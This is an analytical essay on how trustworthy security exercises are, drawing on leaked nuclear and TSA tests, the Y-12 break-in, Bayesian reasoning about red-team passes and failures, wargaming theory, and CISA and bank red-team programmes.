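In April 2006, TSA headquarters e-mailed airport security officials about possible covert tests. The e-mail described a couple who might be carrying them out and mentioned that the woman did not match the photo on her ID card. Staff who had read it could look for the couple instead of the weapon. Kip Hawley, who then ran the TSA, told Congress in 2007 that the agency had not meant to tip anyone off.

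### Attackers whom the guards know

Guards can also prepare for particular attackers without seeing their plans. Before an exercise at Y-12, a guard allegedly followed the mock attackers as they toured the buildings, to see what interested them.

Before September 2001, according to the NRC, the mock attackers at a nuclear power plant often included the plant's own guards, along with guards from other plants and state police officers. Guards who attack their own plant know where their colleagues will run, and their colleagues know how they are likely to move. The exercise then measures how well the two groups anticipate each other, and defenders who beat their colleagues every time might still lose to strangers who use other tactics.

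The NRC replaced these improvised teams in 2004 with a composite adversary force, a standing group of mock attackers recruited from guards across the industry. Trial exercises had shown that the old teams did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reports that the plan appealed to the NRC's staff mainly because members would return to their plants after two or three years and teach the guards how attackers think.

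This is good for training but complicates measurement. Guards taught by a former member also learn how this particular force plans and moves, so their later success against it may partly reflect that knowledge. Industry representatives had the opposite worry, that a permanent force would become so skilled that it exceeded the "design basis threat", the NRC's definition of the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat.

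The mock attackers probably gain more from familiarity than the guards do, because they visit one plant after another, while each plant has to face an NRC-evaluated exercise only once every three years. The NRC argued in 2004 that knowing plant designs would make the attackers better opponents. Outsiders also help keep the attackers from becoming too predictable. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, active-duty members of the US Special Operations Forces help write the scenarios, advise the attackers and evaluate their performance.

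### A guard company that also ran the attackers

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the Wackenhut Corporation to run the new attack force. Wackenhut, the parent of the guard company at Y-12, also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest" in a published letter to the NRC's chairman. A union press release on SecurityInfoWatch, *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*, quotes Representative Christopher Shays as saying the arrangement raised "legitimate concerns" about future exercises.

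The obvious fear was that Wackenhut's attackers would go easy on Wackenhut's guards. A director at the NRC also saw a danger that they might attack harder at plants guarded by competitors. The same conflict of interest could therefore make guards look better than they were at one plant and worse at another. When testers have such a stake, the result depends on their incentives as well as the guards' ability, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

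The company and the trade association responded with three commitments, which the NRC repeated in a letter to POGO. The manager of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its guard business. Members would come from all nuclear sites, including those that competitors guarded, and no member would attack his own site. About a third of the members came from other firms.

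Wackenhut said there was no real conflict of interest because the NRC designed, controlled and judged the exercises. It also argued that any security company would have faced the same suspicion, since one firm or another guarded every plant. The attack force's manager pointed out that a weak performance could endanger Wackenhut's contract. An NRC commissioner thought there had been more reason for concern under the old system, in which guards attacked their own plants.

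These are reasonable answers, though some of the safeguards were weak. The trade association's security director admitted that the association could check the rosters but had to take the chief executive's word about the reporting line. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. In March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep the attackers separate from the guard business moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

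In June 2003 DOE had offered to supply a mock attack force instead, but the NRC's staff left the written proposal out of the five options they sent to the commissioners. DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, a subsidiary that guarded no power plants, so there would still have been a conflict of interest, but a smaller one.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the industry had taken reasonable steps but that nobody could guarantee complete separation. His staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the scenarios. But they learned that an official at one power company had tried to get the date of an exercise as early as possible, and that an employee on loan to the trade association may have supplied it.

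The NRC's inspectors had one useful check against leaked scenarios. They knew where each guard was posted and how long he should take to reach his next position, so a guard who arrived too soon would stand out. This check would be less likely to catch a guard who waited for the alarm but already knew which door to watch, or an attacker who chose a slightly worse route.

The inspector general's inquiry relied on interviews, documents and the three visits. Comparing results at plants guarded by Wackenhut with those at plants guarded by other companies would have checked the effect of the conflict of interest more directly, but it would have required many exercises and some adjustment for differences between the plants.

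### How much difference does a warning make?

Measuring the effect of advance warning would require running the same attack against similar shifts and warning only half of them. The available comparisons don't isolate that effect. At Y-12 in 2003, the guards won two more battles than the computer model had predicted, but that difference includes any error in the model as well as the effect of the leak. The TSA's local and travelling test teams also got different results, but secrecy was not the only difference between the teams.

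Representative Cliff Stearns described another comparison, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, at a 2012 hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). In 2008 the laboratory gave its own physical security a passing mark, and so did the federal managers at the site. DOE's independent inspectors then tested the security and gave the guards' performance the lowest possible rating. This shows the value of an independent test over self-assessment, but it does not isolate the effect of advance notice.

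POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* reports that witnesses called the outcome of one test by independent headquarters inspectors at Y-12 "pretty ugly". The sources are unnamed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the guards did not always perform well, whatever advantages they had.

These cases suggest that defenders tend to do worse when the test is secret and the testers are independent. None of the cases provides a number that another site could use to correct the result of an announced test.

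### The case for giving notice

Nuclear guards carry loaded weapons and expect that intruders may be terrorists. If mock attackers arrived without warning, a guard doing his job well might kill one. After the real intrusion of 2012, Representative Loretta Sanchez said it was fortunate that no "trigger-happy guard" had shot the nun.

The plant also has to stay protected during the exercise. The NRC (2013) explains that a plant therefore needs two sets of security officers, one to fight the mock battle and another to guard the site, and time to organise them. Controllers stand at the posts to keep the exercise safe and settle disputes. It would be hard to bring in all these people without the ordinary guards noticing.

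An announced exercise with several attacks and a discussion afterwards can also teach guards more than a surprise attack that ends in confusion after ten minutes. NRC inspectors visit beforehand to choose possible targets and work through attacks in a tabletop exercise, so they can find weaknesses before the simulated attacks begin.

Advance notice affects some findings much less than others. If guards are posted too far from a pump room to reach it before the attackers, ten weeks' warning will not get them there in time unless the plant moves the posts for the day. An announced exercise can also test whether the guards' plan works once everyone knows an attack has begun, and a defeat is especially worrying when the guards had warning.

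These arguments justify telling a plant the date of a test, but they don't justify revealing the target or telling people who have no use for the information. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had given two of its contractors a three-year schedule, and he could see no operational reason for them to have it. The trade association received dates six months ahead only so that it could pass them on to Wackenhut.

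The NRC calls its exercises the most realistic evaluation of a guard force short of an actual attack. That is a fair description of the fighting, but the guards know the date, so the exercises don't test how they would respond to an unexpected alarm at half past four on an ordinary Saturday, after hundreds of false ones.

### Three activists at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences around the building at Y-12 that stores highly enriched uranium, the material for nuclear weapons. They splashed blood on the building, painted slogans and hammered on its wall. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

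The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded after activists set off the alarms. One officer looked through a movable camera that showed the activists but missed them. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up unannounced at night. The first officer to arrive said he did not notice the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

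A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders got in had been out of service for about six months. Managers had let a large backlog of repairs build up and relied on guards to check whenever broken equipment left a gap. Federal officials told the inspector general that they could not intervene under the contractor oversight system as long as someone had identified the faults and arranged a substitute.

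The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that oversees the weapons sites, had received mostly reassuring reports. The House Armed Services Committee's later hearing, *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), gives the contractor's rating for the year before the break-in, and Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 evaluation* (2013) gives the rating for the year of the break-in. Priest's *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In* (2012) made the 2010 warnings public.

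| Period | Who judged Y-12's security | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DOE's independent inspectors | Their own investigation | Broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards |
| From 2010 | The NNSA's site office, every quarter | The contractors' assessments of themselves | Good performance by equipment and guards |
| Fiscal 2011 | The NNSA, in its yearly rating of the site's operator | A draft written by the operator | "Excellent" |
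| May 2012 | DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security | A review of the alarm system alone | A high probability of detecting intruders |
| Fiscal 2012, after the break-in | The NNSA, in its yearly rating of the operator | The failures of 28 July | "Unsatisfactory" |

The May 2012 review is the most instructive of the favourable assessments because it was largely right. The alarm system detected the intruders, but the review had not covered the guards who were supposed to respond or the site's security as a whole. The NNSA still cited it after the break-in.

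The other favourable verdicts came from people with a stake in them. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance*, contractors had in essence evaluated their own performance since 2007, with some federal oversight. Sanchez said the "excellent" rating had contributed to the operator B&W Y-12's $51 million incentive fee for the year. DOE's own review concluded that weak oversight had "essentially blinded" the NNSA's leaders to the state of the site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

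The independent inspectors of 2010 had no such stake, and they found the same kinds of weakness that the activists later exposed. Officials already had a good warning and had not fixed the problems, so inadequate testing was only part of the failure.

The break-in worked like a no-notice test, since nobody at Y-12 had prepared for it. An announced force-on-force exercise would probably have missed much of what the break-in exposed, because guards expecting an attack would not have mistaken hammering for maintenance, and managers would have had time to repair the camera or post somebody in its place.

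But the activists did not try to enter the building or steal anything. Sanchez called it "extremely robust", and the guards locked down the area after a supervisor arrived. The intrusion is strong evidence about how the guards responded to alarms on an ordinary night, but much weaker evidence about whether armed thieves could have taken the uranium, because a guard force that fails to notice an intrusion may still fight well once it does.

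### The answers in the patrol car

DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 a month after the break-in. Their tests included a written exam for the guards. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before the exam, an inspector found a copy with the answers attached in the patrol car of the guard official who was escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12 National* (2012) traces how a security exam leaked to guards. DOE had sent the exam to B&W Y-12, the site's operator, to check its accuracy. B&W Y-12 forwarded it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, the guard contractor, who sent it to two of his officers. One of them announced at a daily meeting that he had revised "job knowledge questions" and e-mailed them to the shift captains. At least two captains passed them on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

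Everyone at the guard company denied any intention to cheat. The supervisors said they had taken the document for a training aid and had not noticed the heading that marked it as a test. The inspector general did not believe they had missed the heading. The officer who sent the e-mail had warned in it that it "would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". He said he meant only that the questions were sensitive. The company fired him because it thought he had not been fully truthful about a second version of the e-mail, which lacked part of the warning.

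DOE had given the examination to the contractor because federal officials at the site did not know enough about guard operations to check it. The NNSA rejected the inspector general's view that its oversight system was partly to blame, and said that a contractor official had abused his position of trust. He had, but the inspector general's explanation is more complete. DOE's inspectors said that federal officials at many other sites lacked the same knowledge, and the guards' employers will see the questions in advance as long as nobody else can check them.

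The B&W official who forwarded the examination said he had handled such material the same way at another site. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cheating on Energy Department guard force tests was widespread* quotes an unnamed government official as saying of Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, "They did the same thing." The Center reported that nobody had audited the guard force there. WSI-Oak Ridge lost its contract at Y-12, but B&W offered to rehire all of WSI's guards, and nearly all accepted.

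Both confirmed leaks at Y-12 were discovered partly by luck. In 2003 the site manager had a computer prediction to compare with the guards' perfect score, and in 2012 an inspector happened to ride in the right car. A leak that raised the guards' results from poor to merely good might have gone unnoticed.

After the break-in, the energy secretary ordered independent force-on-force tests within 12 months at every site with the most sensitive nuclear material. His deputy, Daniel Poneman, told Congress that the inspectors would also run tests with little or no notice to get a more realistic picture of how the sites would respond.

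## How much can a passed or failed test prove?

Even a secret, independent test without leaks can leave people unsure what to believe. Suppose a red team attacks a navy fuel depot and fails to stop the pumps. The navy wants to know whether the depot would also hold against a foreign state.

If the red team worked under tight limits, one pass should make the navy only slightly more confident. Further passes may add almost nothing, because the attacks that the rules exclude remain untested. The navy usually learns more from a failure, unless the rules also weakened the defenders.

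### What one pass is worth

Imagine 100 depots that look alike. Twenty are strong, meaning that they would hold against a state, and 80 are weak. Nobody knows which are which, so before any test the chance that a given depot is strong is 20 percent. The red team never beats a strong depot, and its rules are so tight that it beats a weak one only 30 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

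If the team attacks all 100 depots, it beats 24 of the weak ones. The other 76 pass, but only 20 of them are strong. A pass therefore raises the chance that a depot is strong from 20 percent to about 26 percent (20 in 76).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the same answer and works for other numbers too:

P(S | pass) = P(S) × P(pass | S) ÷ [P(S) × P(pass | S) + P(W) × P(pass | W)]

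S means the defence is strong, and W means it is weak. P(…) is the probability of whatever is in the brackets, and the vertical bar means "given that".

- P(S), called the prior, is the confidence before the test, here 0.2. P(W) is the rest, 0.8.
- P(pass | S) is the chance that a strong defence passes, here 1.
- P(pass | W) is the chance that a weak defence passes, here 0.7, because the team beats 30 percent of them.
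- P(S | pass) is the confidence after a pass: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.26.

Now suppose a better team beats weak depots 90 percent of the time. Only eight of the 80 weak depots pass, along with the 20 strong ones, so a pass raises confidence that a depot is strong to 20 in 28, or about 71 percent. A summary that reported only "passed" would read the same in both cases.

The first team's pass is weak evidence because most depots would have passed anyway. How confident someone should be after the pass also depends on how confident they were beforehand. Someone who began at 50 percent would reach about 59 percent after the same pass.

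Testers rarely know how often their team would beat a weak defence. The Pentagon's test office lists its red teams' handicaps, such as short tests and limited tools, but that rate can't be calculated from the list. Even a rough estimate is useful, because if the true rate were anywhere between 20 and 40 percent, one pass would leave confidence in the defence between 24 and 29 percent.

### Why more passes may not help

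Repeating the test can make a pass more convincing. If the limited team has a 30 percent chance of succeeding against every weak depot on each attempt, regardless of earlier results, five passes raise confidence that a depot is secure to 60 percent, and ten raise it to 90 percent.

But some weak depots may have flaws that repeating the test cannot reveal. Suppose 40 of the 80 weak depots can be beaten only by methods the rules exclude, such as bribing the outside firm that services the pumps. The team beats the other 40 depots 60 percent of the time, so it still wins 24 times in the first round. One pass again leaves confidence at 26 percent, but later passes now raise it much less.

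| Passes in a row | Confidence if the team could beat any weak depot | Confidence if half the weak depots are out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 34% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 33% |

The 20 strong depots and the 40 unreachable weak ones pass every test, so confidence that a passing depot is strong can never rise above 20 in 60, or about 33 percent. The ceiling could reach 90 percent only if fewer than 3 percent of the weak depots were unreachable. The first-round results are the same in both columns, so the navy cannot tell from them which column describes its situation.

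A red team also may not try an attack because nobody on the team thinks of it. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, write that even expert military red teams "are slaves to their own worldviews". Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which designers of a game about the Iraq war might never have imagined. A test report can list the attacks that the rules excluded but not those that nobody considered, so the true ceiling may be lower than anyone can calculate.

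### Twenty attempts and no break-in

Statisticians can also put a limit on the attackers' success rate without choosing a prior. Call the true chance of success on each attempt q, and the number of independent attempts n. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 attempts with no success, the bound is about 14 percent. That means a true success rate of up to 14 percent remains plausible. Getting the bound down to 5 percent takes 59 attempts, and getting it down to 1 percent takes 299. (This formula puts the whole 5 percent margin of error on one side. The ranges given earlier for GAO's tests split it between two sides, which would make the bound for 20 attempts about 17 percent.)

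Very small tests give almost no reassurance. If regulators had refused all three of the licence applications that GAO reported on in 2016, an attacker's success rate could still plausibly have been as high as 63 percent. Even a 14 percent success rate is high if the attacker can try repeatedly, because five independent attempts would give him a better than even chance of getting in at least once.

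The bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones tried. Suppose testers at the depot tried to climb the fence in all 20 attempts, but a quarter of real attackers would bribe the pump firm and always succeed. The true success rate would then be at least 25 percent, however many attempts to climb the fence failed.

The attempts may not be independent either. Perla argues in the 2008 conference paper *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* that nobody can repeat a wargame exactly, because even the same players have learned something from the first game. Guards who have already faced a mock attack have also learned from it, so counting ten attempts against them as separate evidence exaggerates how well they would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

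### Are failures more informative than passes?

In the depot example, a failed test is far more informative than a passed one because the red team never beats a strong depot. One failure therefore reduces confidence in the depot to zero, while one pass raises it by only six points.

But the failure is decisive only because the example assumes strong depots never lose. In a real test, a strong defence can also lose if the rules handicap the defenders. The table shows confidence after one failure against a team that beats weak defences 30 percent of the time.

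| How often the team would beat a strong defence under the test's rules | Confidence after a failure, starting from 20% | Confidence after a failure, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| 5% of the time | 4% | 60% |
| 15% of the time | 11% | 82% |
| 30% of the time | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, strong and weak defences lose equally often, so a failure is no evidence either way. The last column may help explain why Pentagon programme officials dismissed bad cyber results as unrealistic. Someone who is already 90 percent sure that a system is good, and who thinks the test was fairly likely to defeat even a good one, can still be 82 percent sure after a failure. The arithmetic is correct, though either of those two beliefs could be mistaken.

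By this measure, the NSA team's break-ins of 1997 are strong evidence. The loss of the exposed fleet in 2002 is much weaker evidence. More runs under the same conditions would not have strengthened it, because even a strong fleet might have lost every time.

Players can also make a defence look weak when no rule requires it. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, writes that American players in Cold War games often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them exposed. He thinks players take more risks than real commanders because no lives are at stake, there are often no subordinates to object, and the game ends after the last move. Umpires rarely record such cases, so an analyst who counts the sunken ships may mistake carelessness in the game for a weakness in the fleet.

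Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack held in June 2001, shows how one assumption can exaggerate a failure. Former officials played the leaders of the American government and could not contain the outbreak. According to Perla and McGrady, the designers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which made the epidemic virtually unstoppable. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, then told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the game was poor evidence for it, because even a well-prepared government might have failed under that assumption. The designers knew that setting the rate too low would also mislead, by making the outbreak seem too easy to contain.

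A passed test can be as informative as a failed one. If a red team beats 90 percent of weak defences and 10 percent of strong ones, a pass is as much evidence for a strong defence as a failure is for a weak one. A failure is more informative only when the red team is more likely to miss a weakness than to beat a strong defence, which is common in tests that tightly limit the red team.

Even a constrained team can rule out particular attacks. If it tries to exploit a known software flaw on a computer and fails because the flaw has been repaired, that attack will not work on that computer until somebody changes the software. If three people with ladders set off the alarm at the depot's fence and the guards arrive in time, a similar attack on a similar night will probably fail too. Neither result shows much about an attack by a state that uses its own software or bribes a guard, but the navy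 can stop worrying about the simplest attacks and spend its money elsewhere.

Both results also go out of date. A failure no longer describes the defence once the staff have repaired the gap, though it is still evidence about the managers who left it open. A pass loses value when the staff or the equipment change.

### What wargamers think a game can establish

Many wargame specialists would object to putting percentages on the results. Rubel calls the knowledge games produce "indicative". At best, a game can point to possibilities and likely links between causes and effects, but it cannot predict what will happen.

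Rubel's argument draws on John Hanley, who classified problems by what people do not know about them. In the easier cases, people can calculate the chance of finding a submarine in a particular area or of a weapon hitting its target. Problems are harder when an opponent makes his own choices. In the hardest cases, which Hanley calls structurally indeterminate, people understand too little about the problem to describe it in any of these terms. Rubel puts war in this last group. If he is right, there is no sound way to arrive at a figure like the depot's 30 percent.

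This objection is strong for a game about a future war but much weaker for a live test, where a red team either gets into a computer or does not, and testers can count similar attempts. An official deciding whether to trust a defence also acts on some degree of confidence, even if he never writes it down. Using Bayes' rule requires him to state his assumptions about the red team, although the result is no more accurate than those assumptions.

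Rubel also warns against attaching any significance to how often something happens across games. In his invented example, a type of warship is sunk in two games. In one, the umpires sink it after carefully assessing its defences. In the other, they sink it on purpose to see how headquarters handles the reports, so the second loss is no evidence of how vulnerable the ship is. He also describes a real military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up. The same senior experts tended to attend one game after another, so the count partly measured how often they repeated their opinions.

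Bayes' rule supports both criticisms. If the umpires would have sunk the ship whether or not it was vulnerable, its loss should not change anyone's confidence. An opinion that the same expert repeats at five games should not count as five independent findings. But counting results across games is sometimes justified. Rubel himself notes that Naval War College games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed the importance of island bases between Hawaii and the Philippines, and that the Navy took years to accept this. The repetition presumably made the warning harder to dismiss as an accident of one game.

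Rubel is more willing to trust outcomes when a game follows fixed rules that represent combat well. Even then, a single result may be luck. In one board game at the college, a small red force beat a larger blue fleet after a run of die rolls with a probability of about three in 10,000. When umpires decide outcomes freely, they may choose the situation they need for the next stage and work backwards to the losses that would produce it. Rubel thinks such games can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win. The scripted ending of the 2002 exercise cannot show this either. Blue would have won whether its concepts were good or bad, so under Bayes' rule its win is not evidence that they were good.

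Rubel's main exception is headquarters work, which is real even when the battle is imaginary. He would treat records of that work as experimental data, though with less confidence if the game ran only once. A game can also reveal simple facts. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive.

This exception has limits, as the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 showed. Its players won overwhelmingly by making decisions very quickly over a computer network, and the official judgement afterwards was that such speed was very valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thought that judgement was invalid because the game's directors had pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide fast, which real leaders might not have done. The officers did work quickly, but their victory depended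 partly on this artificial pressure.

Rubel thinks the most important thing a game produces is often an awkward question. He defends the umpires who brought a sunken carrier back in the Japanese game before Midway. He is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. This story comes from the same memoir as the dice rolls, but if it is true, the question mattered more than the number of hits, and no calculation of who won would have reflected it.

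Perla insists that wargaming is not analysis, using "analysis" to mean a scientific method that gives decision makers numbers. He compares one game to a single run of a psychological experiment. He also warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The warning is sound for tightly limited tests, but a pass is still some evidence that a serious weakness is absent. In the depot example, a pass raises the probability that there is no serious weakness by six percentage points with the weaker team and 51 with the stronger one.

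Part of the disagreement is about what games are for. Perla and McGrady want games to give leaders an experience close to that of a real crisis, and to focus on an event's effects rather than its probability. A frightening game can prepare people for an event whose probability nobody can estimate. But someone deciding whether a depot needs another fence has to consider how likely an attack is to succeed, and a vivid experience can make an unlikely attack seem common.

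In the research paper *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017), an Air Force officer and mathematician, rejects the common belief that games are unfit for testing ideas, though he does not think they can generally serve as a single source of truth. Bayes' rule partly supports his view, since a game can test a claim if the result would probably differ depending on whether the claim is true. Scripted games fail that condition, and many others meet it only weakly.

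### How the Pentagon uses its wargames

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials said no single wargame should justify a major decision, and that games should not be the only means of proving or disproving a military concept. Joint planning guidance goes further, saying that wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The two positions are compatible if the guidance means many games combined with other research, which it partly does. After the audit, Becca Wasser, who runs wargames at a Washington think tank, said the department should always pair game results with additional research, according to Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

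Combining results requires records, but GAO found that these were scattered among unconnected systems and that some results were not recorded or shared. The main wargame repository was incomplete because most organisations did not have to use it, and several officials did not know it existed. Officials who wanted to compare all the games about a particular adversary could not do so effectively. If organisers also tend to withhold embarrassing games, the available results will look better than the full set, and adding more of the available results will not correct the error.

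Officials also had trouble finding people qualified to play the enemy. A poorly prepared red player is more likely to miss a weakness, which makes a pass less informative. Military and outside organisers told GAO that a game's design could determine its outcome in advance. One command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it sold. Success in such a game would provide almost no evidence that a system worked, since the game might have favoured it regardless.

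The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations and has carried out three. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for training or qualifying their wargamers. The recommendation for a common way to share wargame data was still open in December 2025, and the department had given no update on the study meant to produce one.

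## Which ways of running exercises have made their results more trustworthy?

Many people have published advice on running better exercises, but hardly anyone has tested whether it works. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases in which organisers did something differently and learned what ordinary tests had missed.

The two best-supported practices are letting unfamiliar attackers work for months without warning the defenders and reporting the first result before anyone helps either side. Sending the report to an outside body also helps, but mainly when somebody there can order repairs.

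### Why red teams fail

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, lists common failures in red teaming. The board advises the defence secretary, and its chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

The board found that some red teams do not take the job seriously. Members of its task force recalled that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams. Other teams lose their independence, sometimes because they try to guess what the sponsor wants. A team can also be too far from decision-makers, have too little contact with the blue side, or leak its findings and lose everyone's trust. Teams that play a foreign enemy may think like Americans or lack the resources to challenge the blue side seriously.

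Avoiding some of these failures can make others more likely. A team that works closely with a programme may start to protect it, but if the team keeps its distance, people may ignore its findings.

The board based its list on briefings and its members' experience, not on a comparison of good and bad teams. Its best example is a navy programme that began in the early 1970s to look for ways the Soviet Union could threaten American missile submarines. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme, but it answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order changes. The board attributed the team's long life to seven such principles, including stable funding and highly competent people, so the example can't show which ones mattered.

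Another of the board's cases shows that good technical work is not enough. For about ten years, the missile defence agency had asked small groups of young officers and civilian engineers to invent ways of beating its defences, without giving them classified information about the system. The groups completed more than a dozen projects, and several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

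The board's historical appendix describes an unusually good solution to the problem of imitating a foreign enemy. In 1945 the British captured the German air-defence command in Denmark intact and ran mock raids against it to test British electronic jamming. The test was still partly artificial. No German fighters took part, and most of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked that part of the system during the war.

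### Five months inside a federal agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect America's civilian federal networks, runs SILENTSHIELD tests that combine independence with close contact. A red team first attacks for months without notice, imitating a foreign state, and then works openly with the defenders. The law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without an agency's permission.

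In July 2024 CISA published an account of a SILENTSHIELD test it had run the year before against a large, unnamed agency. The red team got into one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. It got into the Windows part with a phishing email. There it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive, and it eventually took control of the whole Windows domain.

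It then crossed into the networks of other federal organisations that the agency's systems trusted. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and have legal agreements about them.

The agency's security centre learned of the attack only when CISA announced it, five months into the test. Without the announcement, the defenders might have taken much longer to find out. A two-week test, the usual length in the Pentagon's exercises, might have found the same passwords, but it could not have shown that intruders could use them for months.

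CISA describes the team as undetected throughout this phase, which is true of the security centre but not of everyone at the agency. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including its first deceptive email attachment, but the staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on some servers and never told the security centre. The red team watched them and moved its tools. A test that measured only whether the software could recognise an attack would have overrated the agency's defences.

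After reaching its first objectives, the team used a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. The security centre still did not appear to be investigating.

The joint phase lasted three months. CISA withheld the names of the files and machines it had used, so the staff had to work out their own ways of finding the intruders. They learned that they kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and that they had not monitored one kind of internet traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing so. Their investigators had also trusted file dates that the attackers had changed. The tested agency removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts and rebuilt whole groups of servers.

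CISA reports that the staff's response times improved measurably, but gives no figures. The improvement is also hard to interpret because the team that reported it had coached the staff. A second surprise attack by different people would be better evidence.

The exercise still had some limits. A few trusted people at the agency knew about the test, and the red team told them about the unpatched server soon after getting in. The agency then took more than two weeks to install the patch. The team also left the system logs intact for the defenders to study later. A real intruder would probably have done neither. Both concessions helped the defenders, which makes their failure more convincing.

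### CISA's red teams since the cuts

A SILENTSHIELD test of one agency occupies skilled people for about eight months, and CISA may now have fewer such people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a tester who worked under a CISA contract. He wrote in March 2025 that the government had ended the contract in late February, affecting more than 100 people in a red team and its support staff. The government soon ended a second red-team contract.

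CISA replied that it had ended contracts to save money but had not laid off its red team, whose work continued "without interruption". Both accounts could be true if the contractors left and the government employees stayed. But Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the cuts also included probationary employees on the red teams, which conflicts with CISA's statement.

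CISA as a whole shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. In November 2026, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. None of these accounts gives the number of red-teamers or tests per year, so they do not show how much testing CISA has lost.

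### Secret tests of working bank systems

Bank regulators have done more than most to make long, secret tests routine. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo a similar test, normally at least once every three years.

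In these schemes, testers attack the systems the bank uses every day. The scenarios are based on a specialist intelligence company's study of who might attack that particular bank and how, so the testers don't choose the enemy themselves. Under the EU rules, the intelligence company must be independent of the bank, and the authority reviews the choice of scenarios. Within the bank, only a small control team knows about the test. It hires the testers and manages the risks, while officials from the authority follow the work.

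The EU authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, and the bank has to plan its repairs. The attestation does not mean that the bank is secure. CBEST and TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail result either, which makes it harder for a bank to advertise a narrow test as proof of safety.

The main weakness is that the bank usually selects and pays the attackers, as the nuclear industry did when it hired Wackenhut. Official standards for testers make it less likely that a bank will choose a gentle team, but the bank still has an incentive to do so. The EU law lets some firms use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but they must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders.

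Few results from these schemes have been published. The Bank of England's anonymised summaries of CBEST findings describe common weaknesses, including poor control of accounts and passwords, badly configured or unpatched systems, weak detection, and staff who fall for deceptive messages. These resemble the faults CISA found in the federal agency. But the summaries do not include the counts an outsider would need to work out how often attackers succeed or whether banks are improving, so the case for these schemes rests mostly on their design.

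They are also expensive, and an attack on a working system can leave it less secure. In 2024 a CISA red team got into another organisation through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely. An outside company had left it there after an earlier security test, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

### Reporting the first result before a restart

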